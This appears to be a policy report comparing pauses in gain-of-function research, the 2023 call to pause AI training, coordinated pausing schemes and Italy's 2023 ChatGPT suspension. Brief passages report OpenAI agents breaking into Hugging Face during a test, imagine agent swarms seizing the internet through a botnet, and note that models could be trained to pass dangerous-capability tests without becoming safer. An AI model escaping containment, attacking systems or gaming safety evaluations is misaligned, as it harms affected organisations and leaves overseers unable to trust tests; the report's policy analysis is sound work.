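Gain-of-function research changes a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it partly to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this work for about a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published new policies for such research in February 2013, a month after the researchers resumed.

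The larger halt came in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It also asked researchers to stop similar work already under way, whoever was funding it. Studies of natural viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect, and an agency head could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security.

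The pause initially stopped 21 projects. NIH later let ten of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS teams were trying to breed a mouse that could catch the virus, because other scientists needed such mice to test drugs. In hindsight, the original order mistakenly covered useful work that few people considered dangerous, and NIH used the exemption clause to correct this within months.

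The government planned from the start to use the pause for study. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to recommend a policy. The National Academies of Sciences held two public meetings, and NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon finished a report of more than 1,000 pages in the spring of 2016, about a year and a half into the pause.

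Gryphon found that most gain-of-function experiments would create a virus no more dangerous than those already found in nature. A small share could raise the risk of a pandemic, mainly by helping a virus spread or get past people's immunity. But the firm could only compare one virus with another, not estimate how often a laboratory accident would start a pandemic, because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers made mistakes or caught what they were studying.

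Critics complained that a government can't judge from a comparison whether the work is worth doing. Making a virus twice as dangerous matters far more if accidents happen every year than if they happen once in a thousand years. Gryphon also put numbers on the risks but described the benefits in words, so readers could not weigh one against the other. NIH, which paid for the study, also funded much of the research under review.

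Only working laboratories could have produced the missing accident data. Officials could have collected some of it without pausing any research, by requiring every laboratory to report its spills and infections. Gans describes this kind of learning by doing.

In May 2016, the advisory board adopted Gryphon's distinction and advised the government to add extra review only for the small share of experiments that caused most of the concern. The White House turned this advice into guidance for agencies in January 2017, and NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), published its own framework in December. NIH then resumed funding, with extra review for the riskiest proposals, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

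The gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months, and more than half of that time came after Gryphon had finished its report. The later delay had more to do with officials deciding how to use the information, and with a change of president, than with gathering more of it. The planned length of a pause should therefore include time for decisions after the study ends.

### How the framework worked, and what replaced it

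The HHS framework covered only research reasonably expected to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. NIH decided which proposals to refer, and an HHS panel then judged whether the benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question more safely. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. HHS kept the panel's membership and deliberations private, so outsiders could not tell whether dangerous proposals were rare or NIH was referring too few of them.

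Critics believed the second explanation. They complained that neither the pause nor the policies after it had restricted the most dangerous experiments (Reason, 2025). In 2016, for example, NIH decided that the pause did not cover an EcoHealth Alliance project that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Scientists still argue about whether that decision was right.

The framework did not cover research without federal money. In Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), Karmella Haynes, a member of the advisory board, said that a policy covering everyone would be ideal but that working out how to enforce it was not part of the board's task.

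The Covid pandemic gave the critics more influence. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would send more experiments to special review, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) called it narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would still learn little about the experiments (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

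Laboratories had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later, NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such work (NIH, *Implementation Update*). In June, it defined the term as research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). Scientists had until 30 June, less than two weeks, to report any project that met this definition (Washington Examiner, *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*).

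The reporting demand gave NIH a useful list of projects, but the agency could have asked for the same list without suspending anything. The order did not commission a new study on the scale of Gryphon's. It gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and are likely to have any of seven results. These include helping a germ to spread, resist treatment or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct germ. A single independent board must review any project that might fall into one of these categories before an agency can fund it, and the review normally takes no more than 90 days. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls into one of these categories,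 and the board may check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the new policy is based on the possible consequences of an experiment instead. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the HHS office for health emergencies (ASPR), calls this a "single, clear standard". Lipsitch disagrees, saying in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the government should fund safer laboratories and training rather than prohibit research that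 could help to treat disease.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the affected projects suspended until the agencies had published guidance, due by mid-November 2026, and the review board existed. Forty projects were waiting, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). It seems odd that tuberculosis makes up so much of a list that officials drew up to prevent pandemics, since it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

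The researchers could do nothing to end the pause that began in 2025, because its length depended on how quickly officials did their own paperwork. In 1975, the people who wanted to restart attended the meeting where the rules were agreed. An AI developer under a pause like the 2025 one could answer every question and still wait months because an agency had missed its deadline.

### What carries over to AI

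The US government could pause gain-of-function research quickly because it funded the work and needed no new law to stop issuing grants. The same step would barely slow frontier AI, because private investors and customers pay for most of it. Even in biology, stopping grants does not reach privately funded research, and twelve years of policymaking have not closed that gap. The 2026 policy acknowledges that only a new statute could stop all gain-of-function research, and in November Jones Day (2026) was still reporting that officials would explore ways to reach private funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules for companies and laboratories that order synthetic DNA.

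The 2026 policy does show how a government can use its funding to influence research it doesn't fund, though. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences has to check all its work in the field and report dangerous projects, even if someone else funds them. Governments could attach a similar condition to their contracts with AI companies, requiring them to disclose all their work on frontier models, including models they never sold to the government. Some companies might give up the contracts to avoid the condition.

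The small number of laboratories is a closer match to frontier AI. Few groups could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and NIH stopped only 21 gain-of-function projects in 2014. A few companies build most frontier models today, so a regulator could easily contact all of them. But recombinant DNA work soon spread beyond a few groups, and by 1980 people in Cambridge were already arguing about factories that would use it. AI techniques can spread faster because software is easier to copy than a laboratory.

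Biologists also had the advantage of a subject that stayed the same while they studied it. K-12 was the same strain in 1977 as in 1974, so the Falmouth findings applied to the experiments that followed. Gryphon could spend a year on flu viruses without the risk that laboratories would replace them before the report came out. A year-long study of a frontier model would probably describe a model its developer had already retired, unless the pause also stopped development.

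Commercial interests also make a pause harder to maintain. At the time of Asilomar, recombinant DNA had no practical use, so a scientist who waited seven months risked little more than losing a discovery to a rival. An AI company that stops selling a model loses revenue immediately, and its investors may object. University scientists, supported only by a young industry, helped defeat the 1977 federal bills. AI companies have far more money to spend on lobbying and may be better able to block regulation.

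The polyoma experiment offers the most direct lesson for designing an AI pause. The pause should allow tests that measure the danger, even if those tests involve the paused activity. For a deployment pause, that would mean letting evaluators run the model with its safeguards removed while customers could not use it. Rowe and Martin had a P4 laboratory, built to standards that specialists had developed over many years of working with deadly germs. AI evaluators have no equally proven way to contain a model, as OpenAI discovered when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

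## The six-month pause proposed in 2023

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that tries to steer new technologies away from large-scale harm. A week after the letter, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by early May there were more than 27,000. Daron Acemoglu, who published his model of learning by waiting the same year, also signed.

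No laboratory paused, but the episode is still a useful comparison with the halts in biology because it shows how much governments could learn and do while developers kept working.

### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate halt that would be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". It called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly. The pause would apply only to training, so companies could keep selling GPT-4 and other finished models. The institute wanted researchers to spend the time making those models safer and easier to understand.

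During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit them. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators and track powerful models and large stocks of computing power. The institute left the investigating to companies and experts, and did not ask for officials to have any special right to inspect models or company records during the six months.

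The pause's threshold was vague. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested judging a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. OpenAI had not published that amount for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate how large a training run would violate the pause.

The Future of Life Institute published its policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), three weeks after the letter. They described a pause that would last until developers had protocols to make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That could take far longer than six months, since nobody knew how to prove that a language model was that safe.

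Many of the recommendations were about gathering information. Outside auditors would test general-purpose models before release for risks such as help with weapons, and developers would have to disclose any risks that remained. Companies would need to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, and chips would carry software that alerted regulators to unauthorised training runs. National agencies would have the power to demand reports and audit companies. They would also record accidents and publish general lessons so that developers could learn from each other's mistakes.

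The institute also wanted some rules straight away. Developers of general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm they caused, even if they had not been careless. Governments would require watermarks to help trace leaked models. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto the internet a month before the proposal.

The institute's recommendations did not depend on a pause, and it offered them "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". It still argued for a pause because this would "hold the moving target still" while officials worked, although it admitted that they might not finish in six months.

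### What governments did while nobody paused

By the end of May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", though governments were more active.

| Date in 2023 | Event | What officials gained |
|---|---|---|
| April | The UK sets aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models | Experts of their own who could study and test models |
| July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Promises of testing before release and of sharing information about risks |
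| 15 August | China's interim measures on generative AI take effect | Security assessments and algorithm filings for public services that could sway opinion |
| 13 September | The US Senate holds the first of nine AI Insight Forums | Closed-door discussions with executives and critics |
| 22 September | The proposed six months would have ended | |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | A duty on developers to report on the largest models |
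| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England | A joint declaration on risks and an outline plan for governments to test new models |

The seven companies that made the July commitments included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) explained that they agreed to test their models, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Eight more companies signed up in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action", and officials had no power to enforce them until that action came.

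Some outside testing had begun before the letter. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR. The team concluded that the version it tested did not have the dangerous capabilities it was looking for, but *Coordinated Pausing* points out that OpenAI then released a different version. A pause on training would not have prevented this, because GPT-4 was already finished.

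The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, also opened an investigation into OpenAI that summer. The agency could demand documents while the company kept selling its products.

When the six months ended, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but "no new laws". That was true of Congress, which had held hearings, and of the European Union, which was still working on its draft AI law. He overlooked China's binding measures, though these applied to services offered to the public and not to training a model.

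Biden's order came closest to what the institute had wanted. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Biden could impose this requirement seven months after the letter because the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed him to act without waiting for Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

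The results of the Bletchley meeting were less binding but have lasted longer. The UK turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the countries at the meeting backed the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Did governments need a halt?

Governments clearly didn't need a pause to hire experts, question executives or order companies to report. The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order is the best evidence, because it required companies that were still training models to give officials the kind of facts the Future of Life Institute wanted.

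However, they gained promises and powers during those six months more than knowledge. A pause might have helped them learn faster if companies had been as eager to finish the rules and get back to work as the biologists at Asilomar were. It might also have slowed them down, because much of the alarm in 2023 came from seeing one impressive model follow another, and six months without new ones could have made the problem look less urgent.

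The letter may have prompted some of this activity. The Future of Life Institute noted that UNESCO had used it to press governments to move faster on AI ethics. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new versions of GPT. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had signed partly to see how people would respond.

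Other government work on AI was already under way. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, and the US standards agency published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Chinese regulators released a draft of their measures on 11 April, probably too soon for the letter to have influenced them much. ChatGPT's popularity would have drawn governments' attention even without the letter.

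The events of 2023 don't show whether a pause would have helped. Governments acted after a widely publicised letter called for one, and nobody knows what they would have done without the letter, or with a real pause. If the letter did speed them up, it brought some of the benefits of a pause without developers giving up anything. That may be difficult to repeat. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that people who hear alarms about models that turn out to be fairly harmless may ignore later alarms that are justified.

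### Too short, too vague or too early

Later in 2023, a debate on pausing AI showed that the plain six-month version had little support, even among people who thought AI was dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter.

Some critics objected that governments can't legislate in six months. The institute agreed that its measures would "undoubtedly take longer", but hoped a pause would channel political will towards them. The events of 2023 support the critics on statutes. But officials obtained voluntary commitments in four months and an executive order in seven, so a short pause might have suited such measures.

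David Manheim objected that nobody had set clear criteria for the pause, won the developers' agreement or found a way to monitor them. He thought companies might only pretend to observe a voluntary pause, carrying on as before and releasing their products slightly later. An unmonitored pause could leave officials worse informed, because they might write rules believing that training had stopped.

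Manheim wanted governments to start with monitoring, by requiring reports from anyone building a model larger than GPT-3, GPT-4's much smaller predecessor. He also wanted countries to immediately pass laws banning the training of models larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. *Pause For Thought* describes a related version, in which developers stop only until a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration is ready to check new models. Tying the pause to the regulator ensures that someone is there to use the information. It also makes developers wait longer if the government is slow, as biologists did after the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research.

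Others thought the timing was wrong. They proposed what *Pause For Thought* calls a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Amodei compares studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The difficulty with a surgical pause is knowing when AI is about to become dangerous.

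His comparison is about research on making models safe, but regulators had more basic things to learn. Even without a pause, they could use GPT-4 to practise running tests or to find out what a useful company report looks like, and the UK taskforce did some of this.

By 2026 the objection that a pause would come too early was much weaker. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a six-month pause would cover a large part of the time left to prepare. But legislatures have not become any faster. Trump had also revoked Biden's order, so in 2026 federal officials no longer had the one binding reporting requirement that the US government had created in 2023.

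### The jump after a pause

Another objection was that companies would rush to use all the advances made during a pause as soon as it ended. Chips would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and researchers would keep finding better ways to train models. *Pause For Thought* argues that the resulting sudden leap would replace gradual progress, which lets people find faults in weaker models first.

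The longer the pause, the larger the leap when it ends. Suppose that every six months companies can afford twice as much computation, and better methods make each unit of computation 1.5 times as useful. Companies that kept working would triple their effective computation in six months, perhaps with several models along the way. After a six-month pause, they would make the same increase in one leap. After a three-year pause, the leap would be 3⁶, or 729 times.

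These growth rates are only illustrative, but a threefold jump would have been unremarkable in 2023, because the industry was already making larger ones without a pause. The Future of Life Institute's policy paper cited an outside estimate that OpenAI had used about 71 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, and about eight times as much as any other developer had used for a single model. The objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause, but much stronger against one of several years.

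Even a modest jump in capability after the pause would matter, because the pause was meant to inform regulation. Officials would have spent it studying models built before it began, and would then have to apply their new rules to more capable models they had never seen.

*Coordinated Pausing* recommends restricting large training runs and research that makes models more capable. Restricting such research is hard because some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved but also more useful. The paper suggests limiting the data and computing power available for safety research during a pause.

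Regulators could also end a pause in stages, raising the limit on training runs slightly and testing the new models at each stage. This would resemble the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo favour. But Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in the 2023 debate, thought governments would come under political pressure to lift the restrictions quickly as developers in other countries caught up.

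The risk of a jump has probably grown since 2023. Amodei says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models are increasingly helping to build their successors. If a company stopped training but kept using its best model for research, it could build up improvements faster than human researchers could have in 2023. A training pause today would also need to limit that internal use, which would be harder for outsiders to check than a halt to large training runs.

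### Pausing when a model fails a test

About a week after the institute's proposed six months ended, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Coordinated Pausing*. They propose that laboratories pause together whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design a biological weapon. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

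As well as halting training, developers would keep similar models off the market, restrict access to those already in use and hold back related research papers. Alaga and Schuett suggest that before work resumes, the model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the halt.

They describe four ways to run the scheme. The last column of the table is an inference from who would handle the test results.

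| Version | Who informs other developers | Who decides when work resumes | What a regulator would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer | Whatever companies publish |
| Agreement between developers | The developer | The developers together | Whatever they choose to share |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | Whatever the contracts let the auditor pass on |
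| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | Every failed test, and the course of the investigation |

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor is especially promising because developers might accept it, but they eventually want a legal requirement. The difference is very important if the purpose of pausing is to improve regulation, because a shared auditor could stop the whole industry and find out exactly what had gone wrong without telling the government anything.

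Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause under their scheme, which may be the hardest part to agree on. A company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up, while a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer.

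Alaga and Schuett also warned that some of these tests resemble gain-of-function research, because the tester deliberately tries to bring out dangerous behaviour. The Hugging Face attack, which began during a test in July 2026, showed that this risk was real. OpenAI then paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its models, as AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reported. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, developers of similar models would also have had to stop some of their work.

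Competition law is an obstacle to that kind of joint halt. US and EU law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and a joint promise to stop work might count as one. Alaga and Schuett suggested that companies could each commit to pausing on their own, or pass information through an auditor or regulator instead of talking to each other. The problem remained in 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a slowdown must not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs". Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support.

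John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the laboratory Thinking Machines, didn't want companies to wait for that support. When he signed the July 2026 letter from laboratory staff, he urged companies to start designing ways to coordinate, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi emphasises that the letter asked for tools to slow AI development, not an immediate pause.

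Trump then raised the possibility of further controls on AI, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. OpenAI had disclosed the attack only a week before the staff published their letter, so it is again hard to tell how much the letter influenced him.

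## Suspensions of ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the open letter, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order that made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. It acted because of a data leak, not to slow AI down. Two years later, South Korea's privacy commission got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop new downloads of its chatbot app for about two months. Both were deployment pauses, so the companies could keep training models and serving users in other countries. Both authorities got changes to the product within weeks, but much of what they learned about the companies came before or after the halt.

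### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. The company later counted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected.

The Garante learned of the leak from the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI says it reported the leak to Ireland's data protection authority on 23 March, with a breakdown by country that included Italy, and assumed the Irish authority would pass the report on. If so, the Irish authority had the Italian figures a week before the halt.

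By the time it acted, the Garante had wider complaints. OpenAI had not properly told people, including those who never used ChatGPT, that it was collecting data about them. OpenAI also seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT did not check users' ages, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum of 13. Security Affairs reported that the Garante had also tested ChatGPT and found that some of its statements were false.

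The Garante based the halt on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority temporarily limit how a company uses personal data. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply and to answer the allegations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

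The Garante had restricted the use of data about people in Italy, not ChatGPT itself. Shutting out Italian users stopped OpenAI from collecting more of their conversations, but it did not remove Italians' data from the models, which people elsewhere continued to use.

### Nine conditions

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and two days later its senior managers spoke to the board by video. The company then sent two letters offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, which are listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI could bring ChatGPT back once it had met the first seven, which it had to do by 30 April.

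The table combines two similar conditions about objecting to the use of data.

| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training |
| Show users this information before they register | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Added online forms |
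| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm that they were over 13 |
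| Plan proper age checks | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to run the checks |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements |

Under the GDPR, legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. The Garante would also have accepted consent, but OpenAI could hardly have obtained it from everyone whose words it had copied from the internet.

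OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned the same day, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported. The Garante had taken 12 days to set its terms, and OpenAI took another 17 to meet them. Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that users throughout Europe got a form to opt out of having their chats used for training.

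The two remaining conditions were due after ChatGPT was back, when the Garante had less leverage. OpenAI was supposed to agree on the content of the information campaign with the Garante. Instead, on the day of the deadline, it presented an interview with its chief technology officer Mira Murati and advertisements in two newspapers. The Garante objected strongly. OpenAI then offered messages on television and radio, which the Garante thought unlikely to reach enough people. OpenAI's failure to run a proper campaign later became one of the grounds for a fine.

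OpenAI did better on age checks, naming Yoti one day before the September deadline, so it was still cooperating to some extent after it got its Italian users back. But it had been two days early in meeting the conditions for its return, and it never satisfied the Garante on the campaign.

### When OpenAI answered the questions

On 4 April, a few days into the halt, the Garante asked OpenAI how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data, how it kept out young children and what had happened in the leak. The Garante made the request under a power to demand information, which it can use whether or not it has stopped a product. OpenAI sent its main reply on 19 May, three weeks after ChatGPT had returned.

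In its reply, OpenAI said it trained its models on public internet data, licensed data, and material from users and paid trainers, and excluded websites with large amounts of personal data. The Garante sent more questions in October, and in November OpenAI disclosed that more than 99 per cent of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude all personal information at the start, because a model needs some to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. If the model made false statements about someone, OpenAI tried to correct them with further training. When that failed, it tried to keep the information out of the model's answers.

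Officials would need facts like these to write rules about training data, and OpenAI supplied them while its product was on sale.

The Garante learned some things during the halt. In its letter of 6 April, OpenAI cited both legitimate interest and its contract with users as legal grounds. The Garante found this confused and later cited it as a sign that the company had not thought the matter through. On 28 April, OpenAI also had to admit that it was still working out how to correct false statements about people.

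The Garante particularly wanted to know whether OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it started training on people's data. OpenAI had drafted a risk assessment on 24 February 2023, more than a month before the halt, so the Garante could have asked for it in March, but the version it received had been updated on 19 May. In November the Garante received a second, undated document, in which OpenAI weighed its interests against people's rights. Without a date, the Garante could not tell from it what the company had decided or when.

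The Garante did not require OpenAI to hand over documents before ChatGPT could return. The first seven conditions all concerned what OpenAI told people, the legal ground it relied on and the tools it gave them. They improved the service for users, but the Garante gave up its best chance to demand the company's internal records. A regulator that pauses a product to learn about it should probably require such records before the product returns.

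### The European task force, the fine and the court

The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national privacy authorities coordinate, discussed the Italian order and set up a task force on ChatGPT in April 2023. The Garante said it would continue its inquiry partly through this group, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

The task force published its report in May 2024, 13 months later. The report offered only preliminary views because the national investigations were still open. One view was that warning users about possible mistakes is not enough to meet the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The task force had also drawn up a common list of questions for OpenAI, which an authority could send without first blocking ChatGPT.

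The Garante formally accused OpenAI of violations in January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November, 19 months after the halt. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak, could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis before training, had not informed people adequately, had no age checks and had not run the 2023 campaign properly. On 20 December it announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Chiara (2025) discusses the decision together with the European opinion on AI models from the same period.

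A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction, not because of how OpenAI had handled people's data. Under the GDPR, a company with its EU base in one country normally deals with that country's authority, even when its conduct affects people across the EU. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian halt, and the Irish authority recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by that date. It had sent the Irish authority the files on those that were continuing.

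The judge disagreed, relying in Tribunale di Roma (2026) on guidance from the European Data Protection Board that an open case moves to the new lead authority if a company acquires an EU base before the final decision. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Because she decided that the Garante was the wrong authority, she did not examine OpenAI's other objections. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, point out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

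The same court had suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante later removed the decision from its website.

The ruling did not concern the 2023 halt. OpenAI had no recognised EU base then, and the judge noted that the GDPR in any case lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures. This exception did not cover the fine that the Garante imposed a year and a half later. National authorities can still halt a chatbot quickly, but they may lose authority over the case before they finish investigating it. In Italy, the halt led to changes in the product within a month, but after three years the investigation had produced no valid ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

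### What the ban cost, and how people got round it

ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy almost overnight, so economists could compare people there with similar people elsewhere. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University studied software developers on GitHub, a website that lets programmers store and share code and records each change they make.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported its first results while Italy's ChatGPT ban was still in force. It compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France, measuring how much Italian output changed after the ban and subtracting the change in the other two countries over the same days. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half on the first two working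 days, then recovered. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear change, and neither did broader measures of activity.

Only about 2.4 per cent of these users published anything on a typical day, so the fall of a half was a drop of 1.2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the ban. It found no clear effect on overall output, but the chance that an Italian user closed an "issue", such as a reported bug, fell by about a third from an average of 1.4 per cent a day.

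In the first two working days of the suspension, less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to record any productive activity, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not easily spot, though they also mention that it may have just been a distraction. The gain shrank over the following days.

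*Beyond Code* (2025) used a similar method but found that the productivity of users in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent in the first week of the ban. It is therefore unclear whether the ban made programmers more or less productive, at least for beginners. None of these estimates is evidence that four weeks without ChatGPT did lasting damage to Italian software.

They also leave out most of the disruption a wider pause would cause. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, so programmers lost only one of their AI tools. A halt covering every developer would leave them fewer substitutes. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, and people depend on such tools much more in 2026.

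Many Italians got around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and instructions for using one to reach ChatGPT soon appeared online. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used searches in other EU countries to estimate how much people in Italy would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, searches were 52 points higher than this estimate on a 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent.

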